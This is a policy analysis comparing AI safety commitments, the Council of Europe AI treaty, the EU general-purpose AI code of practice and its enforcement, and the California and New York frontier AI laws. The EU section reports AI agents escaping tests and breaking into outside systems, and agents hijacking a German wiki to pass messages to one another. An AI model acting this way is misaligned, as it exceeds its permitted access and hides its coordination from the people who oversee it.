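The French safety organisation CeSIA objected that the Paris Call "lacks teeth", according to an article by Stanciuc that also points to the absence of shared limits on risk. The text supports this criticism, since it contains no threshold above which a company must hold back a model.

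The Seoul commitments would require a company to withhold a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon if safeguards could not bring the risk below the company's own threshold. Under the Paris Call, the developer would have to disclose the danger, be able to shut the model down and perhaps let an outsider evaluate it. The developer could then release the model without breaking any specific promise in the text, unless a national safety standard prohibited it.

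This comparison is slightly unfair to the Paris Call, which builds on the Seoul commitments rather than replacing them. The five companies that signed both texts are still supposed to observe their own thresholds. But since 2024 several large developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have weakened their promises to stop unilaterally, and a call that restated clause IV would have put some pressure on them. Governments had once expected the 2025 summit to produce shared red lines, but these were still undefined 21 months later.

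Before CeSIA's criticism appeared in the press, Macron wrote on the day of the meeting that it had obtained commitments from everyone on three priorities: independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and making developers responsible. "Everyone" overstated the agreement, since the American Treasury Secretary had taken part but his government had not signed.

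A better defence of the text is that common measurement has to come before common limits. Governments can't agree that a certain test result should stop a release while every laboratory runs a different test. On this view, any limit set before the evaluation framework exists would be meaningless or wrong. SaferAI, which has graded companies' safety frameworks severely, and LawZero, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio's organisation, both supported the text, which suggests that some demanding critics found it worth having. The argument would be much stronger if the framework had a due date, because without one, the need to measure first can be used to justify delaying limits indefinitely.

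### Four texts compared

| Text | Who signed | How precise were the safety promises? | Was there a deadline or review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China; nine companies joined a separate session on testing | Low: governments and companies should work together on testing | No deadline for companies |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU signed the governments' declaration; 16 companies, later 20, signed the company commitments | Highest: publish thresholds and hold back a model that exceeds them | Frameworks due by the Paris summit |
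| Paris, February 2025 | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission, without the US or UK; one AI company | Very low: the earlier commitments are noted | None for the frameworks |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nine states and nine companies, without the US or China | Mixed: clear on shutdown, vague on evaluation and incidents | None |

The signatory governments have changed considerably. The United States signed at Bletchley but refused to sign either the 2025 Paris statement or the 2026 Paris Call. China signed at Bletchley and at Paris in 2025 but did not join the Paris Call. Britain refused to sign the 2025 statement, then returned to sign the Paris Call. This is consistent with the reason it gave for refusing, since the Paris Call is much more specific about cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control than the 2025 statement was.

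The text with the most signatories has the weakest safety content. One would expect this if each additional government brings its own priorities and can refuse wording it dislikes, but four texts are too few to establish a pattern, and the French hosts had chosen a broader subject in 2025. A smaller group can agree on firmer language more easily, but none of the nine governments here is the home government of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

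Of the four, only Seoul gave companies a deadline, and deadlines are the feature with the best evidence of an effect. The Paris Call mentions "the urgency of achieving tangible and immediate results" and could easily have included deadlines too, such as six months for a draft incident-reporting format or a fixed day by which each developer had to describe its shutdown mechanism.

The British government wants to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The United States and China, whose developers matter most, both belong to the G20, so a text agreed there could cover both governments if Britain can persuade them to accept it.

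## The Council of Europe treaty: binding on states, optional for companies

The summit texts are not legally binding, but one negotiation that companies and campaigners attended as observers did produce a treaty. The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Governments that ratify it take on legal duties, and each decides how far to extend them to companies. Two years later, too few had ratified the treaty for it to enter into force.

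### Two committees, 2019 to 2024

The Council of Europe created its Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence, or CAHAI, in September 2019 to study whether a legal framework was feasible. Member states took the decisions. Companies, academics and civil society groups could speak, submit written proposals and join working groups, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), an interview-based study of the negotiations. CAHAI recommended a binding treaty, and most participants in a 2021 consultation supported the idea. Some respondents, particularly companies and technical experts, worried that rigid rules would hold back innovation, and some argued that self-regulation could replace binding rules.

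A second body, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), took over in 2022 to negotiate the text. Only the 46 member states could vote. The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) lists eleven non-European states that took part as observers, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan. It also counts 68 observers from civil society and industry. They included the International Chamber of Commerce and the Partnership on AI, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*. Meta, Microsoft and IBM also took part.

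Academics at the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, helped write HUDERIA, a step-by-step method for assessing how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In January 2023 the committee decided that the method would be separate from the treaty and not legally binding, so governments may ratify the treaty without using HUDERIA.

### The closed drafting group

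At the same January meeting, observers challenged their exclusion from drafting the treaty. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) records that the committee had decided the previous September to give the drafting to a group limited to potential parties, meaning states and the EU. AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials, the Istanbul Bar Association and other observers wrote to the chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, asking to join the group or at least to watch it work. Four member states supported letting observers follow the drafting more closely, but the committee upheld its decision.

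The minutes do not identify who proposed the closed group. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* cites a Euractiv report that the United States requested it to keep countries' positions private. Euractiv's anonymous sources also said that there was no formal decision in September, and that the secretariat recorded one under American pressure. The voting members did confirm the arrangement in January. Officials later told Hoxtell that leaks had been complicating the talks and that a smaller group would work faster, which is consistent with the motive Euractiv reported.

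Statewatch overstated the case when it wrote that civil society had been excluded from the process. Observers kept their seats in the plenary, which met before and after each drafting session. They could propose wording there, and Schneider promised them the new drafts with reasons for each change.

But observers could no longer hear governments negotiate the wording, or object to a sentence before governments had settled it. The group's documents were confidential, so observers could not freely consult their own members, and the timetable left them little time to comment. Civil society had taken part in every meeting of the first committee, according to a 2023 article in Verfassungsblog, a legal blog.

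Companies lost the same access, but it cost them much less. Hoxtell found that they said little in the negotiations because they realised early that the treaty would create no new direct obligations for them. Their attendance fell considerably after the committee released a consolidated draft in July 2023. Industry groups could also lobby governments directly. Three of them wrote to Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, urging him not to support binding requirements for the private sector, according to SIIA's *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts*. (The headline has the letter's position backwards.)

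### What a government promises

The treaty's duties fall on "each Party", meaning each state that ratifies it or the EU. The main ones, in the text published by the Council of Europe (2024), are to:

- keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, and protect elections, courts and public debate from its misuse
- have rules on transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability
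- make sure that people whose rights an AI system significantly affects can get enough information to contest its decisions, and can complain to an authority
- assess and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, with testing before first use "where appropriate"
- consider whether some uses need a ban or moratorium
- give an independent body the powers and resources to oversee compliance.

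These obligations are legally binding but loosely worded. A party must "adopt or maintain" measures, so its existing laws may be enough. According to the explanatory report, the treaty is not intended to create new human rights, and non-binding guidance can count as a measure. A country with strong anti-discrimination and privacy laws could ratify the treaty and change very little.

On the three scales of legalization, the treaty scores high on obligation and low on precision and delegation, like the 1985 ozone convention. The preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, so detailed rules could follow, as they did for ozone, but the parties don't have to negotiate any.

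### How the treaty reaches a company

Article 3 requires governments to apply the whole treaty to systems that companies run on behalf of public authorities. For other private activity, governments must "address risks and impacts" in a manner that fits the treaty's purpose. Each government must declare whether it will do this by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures".

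Suppose a developer sells software that ranks job applicants, and the software wrongly marks down people who have taken parental leave.

| Who uses the software | What the government must do | What the developer could expect |
|---|---|---|
| A public employment office | Apply the treaty's duties | Demands for documentation, risk assessment and a way for applicants to contest a ranking |
| A private employer, in a country that applies the duties to companies | Apply the same duties to private use | Similar demands, usually through national law |
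| A private employer, in a country that chose other measures | Address the risk in some appropriate way | Perhaps only a voluntary code, alongside existing employment law |

In the third case, the developer could decline to sign the code without breaching anything. A rejected applicant might still have a claim under ordinary discrimination law, but she would have had that claim without the treaty. Even in the second case, the developer's duties come from national law, so they are only as strong as that law, whether new or existing.

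Governments that join the treaty cannot lawfully ignore the private sector. Hoxtell's description of companies as exempt unless a government opts in is close to the practical result, but it understates this duty. The explanatory report, a guide to the treaty rather than an authoritative interpretation, describes the duty as binding but accepts "voluntary measures" as a way to fulfil it. A government could therefore try to satisfy a binding treaty with something like the White House pledges of 2023, which covered bias and privacy. Governments may also amend their declarations at any time, so one that applied the treaty's duties to companies could later stop doing so.

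The treaty would do little to restrain a developer of frontier models before release. It excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An AI agent that broke into a hospital's records during a test might fall under that exception. But the treaty sets no level of danger at which a developer must hold back a model.

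### The bargain over companies and national security

The European Commission, negotiating for the EU, wanted the treaty to cover companies by default and let governments opt out. The United States wanted companies excluded unless a government chose to include them. The Biden administration had little legal authority to regulate private AI and did not want to act before Congress did. The talks stalled in January 2024, when the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that covered companies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). The United States had no vote in the committee, but it had more influence than most voting states because the members wanted its signature.

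The positions were reversed on national security. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, partly so that governments that abuse human rights could not join and then excuse their conduct on security grounds. EU governments had insisted on exempting national security from the EU's AI Act, so the Commission, the other dominant negotiator, had no mandate to agree and kept it out of the treaty too.

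Under the final text, a party need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, whether an agency or a private contractor carries them out. National defence is outside the treaty. An intelligence service could use software to sort intercepted messages without applying the treaty's duties, but the treaty would apply if the police used the same software to investigate burglaries, because it covers ordinary law enforcement. Exempt security activities must still comply with international human rights law, a condition that Hoxtell credits to civil society. Governments were already subject to that law, so the condition mainly prevents them from citing the treaty as an excuse for violating it.

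### Reports but no penalties

Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each party must report on what it has done, covering private companies as well as public bodies. The reports go to a Conference of the Parties, where member governments review how the treaty is working. These governments will also decide what the reports must contain, so the first to ratify will have unusual influence over how much every party discloses.

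The conference can make recommendations and help to settle disputes, but the treaty gives it no power to fine governments or order them to change their laws. If two parties disagree about what the treaty means, they must negotiate or use another peaceful method that both accept. A government can leave the treaty on a little over three months' notice.

National courts may provide some enforcement. Hoxtell expects judges, and indirectly the European Court of Human Rights, to use the treaty when they apply existing rights to AI. That could help someone challenge a public agency's automated decision, although no court can base a ruling on the treaty's own obligations until it is in force.

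### One ratification

Twenty states and the EU had signed the treaty by 23 October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Fifteen of the states are Council of Europe members. The other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

Signing shows that a government supports the text, but a signatory takes on the treaty's duties only by ratifying. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The database's October record lists no other ratification. The treaty needs five, including three by member states of the Council of Europe, which the EU is not. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if four more signatories had ratified the day after the October record, the treaty could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027.

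Only three signatories have declared how they will treat companies:

| Signatory | Choice for private companies | Ratified by 23 October 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Applies the treaty's duties through the AI Act | Yes |
| Norway | Applies the treaty's duties | No |
| Ukraine | Will take other appropriate measures, which it does not specify | No |

The EU's declaration is the firmest because the AI Act, which carries penalties, already backs it. For the same reason, the declaration probably adds little to what companies in Europe must do. Hoxtell reports that EU officials knew during the talks that complying with the AI Act would satisfy the treaty. Ukraine's declaration repeats the treaty's wording, and a developer can't tell from it what to expect.

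### What the flexibility bought

The treaty's defenders argue that a strict treaty with few members would have done less good than a flexible one with many. Germany, France and Spain were among the EU states that put wide participation ahead of ambitious wording. Schneider argued that the rules had to be "binding yet flexible" so that countries could adapt them to their own legal systems. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention somewhat supports this argument, because it also relied on broad principles and gained members far beyond Europe.

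All five governments that had threatened to stay out because of the company provision signed, so the compromise achieved its aim, at least on paper. According to the explanatory report, governments that do not yet apply the duties to companies are expected to develop their approach over time.

Critics objected that companies design and run many of the systems that threaten people's rights. Access Now, which had called for binding safeguards when it left the Partnership on AI, joined AlgorithmWatch and others in an open letter, ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs*. They wanted equal coverage of the public and private sectors and no blanket exemption for security. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty, but Concerns Remain*, the Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the text "does not cover to an equal extent public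 and private actors".

The critics have the stronger case so far. The concession on companies will stand unless the parties amend the treaty, but the five governments that demanded it have only signed the treaty. By late October 2026, none had ratified it or declared how it would treat companies. Europe accepted a weaker text largely to bring in the United States, which is home to most of the leading developers but may never be bound by the treaty. Hoxtell thinks American ratification is highly unlikely under President Trump.

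A treaty that covered companies by default might have had the same trouble, because governments would have had to ratify and enforce it too. Britain, Canada and Japan could still strengthen the defenders' case by ratifying the Council of Europe treaty, particularly if they applied its duties to companies, as Norway did.

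## The EU code of practice: mixed drafting backed by a statute

The EU could apply the Council of Europe treaty to companies because it already had the AI Act, a statute with fines. The Act also gave a multistakeholder body the unusual task of helping to work out how AI developers could meet duties that legislators had already imposed. Companies, researchers and campaigners took part, and the resulting general-purpose AI code of practice came out on 10 July 2025.

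### Why the statute needed a code

The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose AI models took effect a year later. These duties apply to "providers", the companies that put these models on the EU market. Under Article 53, every provider must document its models, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content.

Article 55 adds duties for the most capable models, which could cause harm on a large scale, or "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it, according to an explanation by the European Commission. As Oliver, Peukert and colleagues quote the article in *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the provider of such a model must:

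- evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, which include attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, sale or use
- track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

These duties are binding but imprecise. A company that reports a break-in to the AI Office after three weeks could argue that the delay was not "undue" because its investigation took that long.

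European product-safety laws usually solve this problem with harmonised standards, detailed rules written by European standards bodies. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the AI Act also relies heavily on them. No standards were ready for general-purpose AI models, so Article 56 provided for a code of practice, which the drafters described as a bridge until standards arrive.

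### What a signature changes

A provider that signs the code can use it as proof of meeting the Act's duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office will then focus on whether the provider follows the code. Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) that signatories could also expect smaller fines. The AI Office also chairs a taskforce where signatories discuss how to apply the code consistently.

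A provider that does not sign the code has the same duties under the Act as one that does. It must tell the AI Office how it complies instead, and the Commission expects it to explain why its measures are enough, for instance by comparing them with those in the code. It may also face more demands for information and access to its models. The law firm Bristows read this as a message that not signing "may be more trouble than it's worth".

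A company that signs the code can still face penalties. The drafts state that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A signatory may also withdraw at any time. The code is therefore a voluntary commitment, and the binding part is the Act.

If a signatory skipped a test that the code requires, the Commission could not fine it merely for breaking the code. But the Commission could ask how the company had met its legal duty to evaluate the model, and the company could no longer give the easiest answer, that it had followed the code.

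### Thirteen experts, 1,400 participants

The Commission opened a consultation in July 2024. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the first plenary on 30 September, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and the total eventually passed 1,400. The participants came from companies, universities, civil society, copyright holders and national governments.

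The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, and these experts wrote every draft of the code. The participants did not vote on it. One group covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered systemic risk, and their chairs were Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake.

| Stage | Date | Written submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Opening consultation | Closed September 2024 | 427 |
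| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 354 |
| Second draft | Between the first and third drafts | 336 |
| Third draft | Comments due by 30 March 2025 | More than 1,600 in total by the end of the process |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | |

The counts for the first three stages come from *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025). The Act had called for the final code by 2 May 2025, but it came more than two months late. Companies therefore had about three weeks to study it before their duties began. Partly for this reason, the Commission promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they could not carry out every measure immediately.

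The chairs controlled the wording. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, had to judge whether the code was adequate. No company or campaign group had a veto. But the code would have been nearly useless if no large developer signed it, so the chairs had a strong reason to write one that companies could accept. The Act limited the companies' leverage by letting the Commission impose common rules if an adequate code was not ready by August 2025.

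### From "without undue delay" to five days

The duty to report serious incidents shows how the drafters developed the law's wording. In November 2024 the chairs largely repeated the Act and listed questions they could not yet answer, including "What does a serious incident entail?" The final version is in the safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The last column of the table below is based on a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025).

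| | The AI Act | First draft, November 2024 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to report | "serious incidents" | "serious incidents and near-misses" | Serious incidents |
| How soon | "without undue delay" | "without undue delay" | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| What to include | "relevant information" | "any relevant information" | Timeline, harm, people affected, chain of events, the model's part in it, root cause and corrective action |
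| How to find incidents | "keep track of" them | Set up a process and name the staff responsible | Also watch the news, research and incident databases, and give users and others a way to report |
| Follow-up | "possible corrective measures" | Decide in advance what corrective measures are possible | Updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution |

A provider has five days after becoming aware of a serious cybersecurity breach to file its first report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. It has fifteen days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. If a company learns on a Monday that its agent has broken into a hospital's network, its first report is due by Saturday. Two people with the same evidence would agree on whether the company had met that deadline, which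 they could not do if the standard were "undue delay".

The duty also became narrower, because companies no longer have to report near-misses in their own right. This mattered in 2026, when OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months, made about 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to one another. The incident didn't clearly involve a security breach or serious harm, so neither deadline obviously applied. The first draft's wording would have been more likely to cover it, although the chairs had not defined a near-miss.

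It is hard to credit either change to a particular group. Campaigners and researchers presumably welcomed the deadlines, and companies had an obvious interest in dropping near-misses. But in their opening statements, the chairs thank participants for their feedback without attributing any change to a company or campaign group.

The code's requirement for outside testing developed similarly. In the first draft, signatories promised "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", and the chairs asked when such testing might be counterproductive or unnecessary. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the final code requires qualified independent evaluators unless a company has shown that its model is about as safe as an existing one, or it cannot find any evaluators after reasonable efforts.

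The second exception is weaker, because a company that offers poor terms may find that no evaluator accepts them. But evaluators must get much deeper access than Britain's testers usually had in 2024. This access may include a model's internal signals, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards.

### Privileged access and overreach

Critics complained that model providers had privileged access to the chairs. The official account partly supports this complaint. Providers had their own workshop on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out. When the third draft appeared, the European Commission offered dedicated workshops to providers and member states, while the chairs planned to invite civil society and other businesses to additional ones.

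The Commission and the chairs had a reasonable case for separate meetings. Providers have to carry out the measures, and they know best what a test costs or how long it takes to trace an incident. The AI Office had chosen chairs without financial interests, and the chairs took written comments from every group. There were eventually 40 workshops, which also left room for groups other than the providers.

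Equal formal access would not have given the groups equal influence. Participants had two weeks to comment on the 36-page first draft. A large developer can assign a team of lawyers and engineers to such a task, while a small campaign group may have to drop its other work. Later rounds had the same imbalance.

Companies made the opposite complaint, that the code demanded too much. Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign, according to Khayat, a lawyer at the French firm UGGC Avocats. Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act.

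The Commission replies that the code "does not impose obligations" and only helps providers meet those they already have. This is legally correct, since a provider may comply in another way, but it is less convincing in practice. Article 55 requires adversarial testing but does not say that outsiders must do it, and the chairs had to rely partly on one of the Act's explanatory recitals for their measure on independent experts. If the Commission asks a company that hasn't signed to compare its practices with the code, the code becomes the benchmark for that company too.

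That doesn't show the chairs exceeded their task, because they had to turn "state of the art" into something a company could do, and someone would have seen any specific answer as an addition. Meta's objection is also weaker because companies were allowed to comply in ways other than following the code.

### Who signed

The first list of signatories, published on 1 August 2025, had about 26 companies (Kroet 2025, for Euronews). By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 full signatories and listed xAI separately.

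| Position | Companies | What it has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 13 others | That it follows the code |
| Signed only the safety chapter | xAI | That it follows the safety chapter, and meets the transparency and copyright duties in some other way |
| Refused | Meta | That it meets all its duties in some other way |

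The Commission does not explain why the list became shorter. Some companies may have withdrawn, but the Commission warns that signatures can take time to appear. None of the main Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai, is on the list.

xAI said that it supported AI safety but regarded the copyright provisions as overreach and other parts as harmful to innovation. Its choice is useful evidence about the safety chapter, because a company that was willing to reject the rest of the code in public accepted the part about severe risks. It is weaker evidence that the chapter is demanding, since xAI had already published a safety framework after the Seoul summit.

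Companies that don't sign the code face extra scrutiny, a form of pressure meant to make signing attractive. According to Bertuzzi, the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, but this is an exaggeration, since Meta refused.

### The Commission starts to enforce

For the first year the duties applied without fines. The Commission's powers began on 2 August 2026, and models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A list by the law firm Wilson Sonsini shows how much more the AI Office can do than any of the bodies behind the voluntary pledges. It may:

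- demand information and documents
- obtain access to a model and evaluate it
- require a company to reduce a risk
- in serious cases, ask a company to restrict a model, withdraw it or recall it
- impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The percentage becomes the higher limit once turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A company can also be fined just for refusing to answer a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

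The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only if those fail. Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By late August the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*), roughly one company for each person in the unit.

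The most serious inquiries concern OpenAI and Anthropic, over the Hugging Face hack and other break-ins by AI agents during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed the inquiries on 14 October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

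On the same day, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests sent so far dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. A few days earlier, she had said the security questions included whether models ran in environments they could not break out of. She did not name the companies.

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could begin that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any EU-based organisations. Two days after the first report, it still said publicly that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

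### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market or in service, as MLex (2026) explained in September. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether it covers an agent that escapes from a closed test, because the developer did not plan a real-world test but the agent acted on real systems.

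The Commission reads its powers broadly. It told Soares, for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), that the duties on systemic risk last "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Article 55 supports this reading because it requires providers to deal with risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. It would be odd to include development if the duties covered nothing before the sale. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents might amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

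Against this, a company could argue that there is no product to regulate if a model never goes on sale. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built on ideas such as "placing on the market", and that experts disagree about how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models. A company could add that legislators wrote the exemption to protect exactly this activity, in which developers look for dangerous behaviour before customers can encounter it.

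Much may depend on which models were being tested. The exemption covers models not yet on the market, so a company testing one it already sells in Europe would have a weaker defence. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested another route, examining whether the companies have kept their promises under the code. As signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to reassess risks after serious incidents, report cyber incidents and add safeguards when risks become unacceptable.

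But the Commission has made this route harder by telling companies that the code would not extend their obligations or go beyond the scope of the Act. If the exemption covers a test, the Commission can't fine a company for breaking a promise in the code about that test. The code would then be no more enforceable during testing than the Seoul commitments are.

The Commission should probably win the general argument that a provider must manage risks during development, because otherwise the word "development" in Article 55 would have very little effect. It is much less certain that the Commission can fine a company for a particular accident in a test. A court may eventually have to decide, or legislators could amend the exemption. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the powers are already sufficient and that the AI Office mainly needs political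 support, money and technical staff.

### What the code added to the Act

Legislators and the drafting forum contributed different things:

| Subject | From the Act | From the code |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | A duty to report without undue delay | Deadlines, contents and follow-up |
| Testing | A duty to evaluate the model and attack it | Independent evaluators, and the access they need |
| Managing risk | A duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk | A safety framework with criteria for acceptable risk |
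| Enforcement | Demands for information, access to models, recalls and fines | None |

The forum made the Act's duties considerably more precise. The chairs listed the Seoul commitments and the G7 code of conduct among their sources, which supports the view that voluntary forums prepare material for law. But legislators had passed the Act before the drafting began. The code therefore shows that a forum can be productive once companies know they will have duties whatever it decides, but not that such a forum leads to a statute.

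The third draft shares a weakness with the voluntary pledges because companies still compare a model's risks with acceptance criteria they define themselves, much as they set their own thresholds under the Seoul commitments. But the AI Office can now ask to see companies' evidence and challenge their judgement.

The early evidence of changed conduct is mixed. In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. OpenAI did not report the incident, although the Commission has acknowledged that the Act required it to. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about the German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, but it is unclear which duty the company was fulfilling. Fortune (2026) reported that no American law required OpenAI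 to disclose the episode.

The Commission could impose fines in September but not in May, which may explain the difference. But the wiki had also been in the news for about two weeks when the Commission confirmed the report, so OpenAI had little left to hide. A better test of the fines' effect will be whether companies report incidents that nobody outside has discovered. The public may not find out, because the reports go to the AI Office and national authorities, which do not have to publish them.

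## California and New York: publishing a safety framework becomes a legal duty

California wrote an existing company practice into law, whereas European legislators passed the AI Act before anyone drafted its code of practice. Companies began publishing safety frameworks in 2023, and in September 2025 California required the largest developers to publish one and follow it. New York has since adopted a similar law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

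### A veto and a narrower bill

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then convened a group of experts to work out a different approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The California Legislature's floor analysis, *Artificial intelligence models*, lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

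SB 53 requires less of companies than initial proposals, which the law firm Steptoe notes would have required third-party audits and, for certain AI, a "kill switch". *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law.

### What California requires

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together also pass the $500 million revenue threshold. All frontier developers must report serious incidents, publish basic facts about each new model and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers need a safety framework. The act's penalties also apply only to them, so a smaller frontier developer that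 hid an incident would break the law but face no fine under the act.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the framework to describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment, protection of model weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The act counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, and only if the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

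Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The act covers four kinds of incident: compromised model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer. The Frontier Act, the congressional bill of July 2026, covers much the same four. In California, compromised weights and loss of control count only if they lead to death or injury, and deception counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

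The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will send the legislature an anonymised summary each year.

The whistleblower rules bar developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

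The act's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). Late amendments narrowed eligibility, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). An engineer in another role could still use California's general whistleblower law to report a breach of the act, but she would have less protection if she reported a danger that broke no rule.

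### New York's version

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes with legislators. She had objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed those changes into law on 27 March 2026, according to a law firm's timeline, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

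The amendments brought the act close to California's. They adopted the same revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Legislators had already dropped a duty to hire third-party auditors, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, still differs from California's in several ways:

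| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
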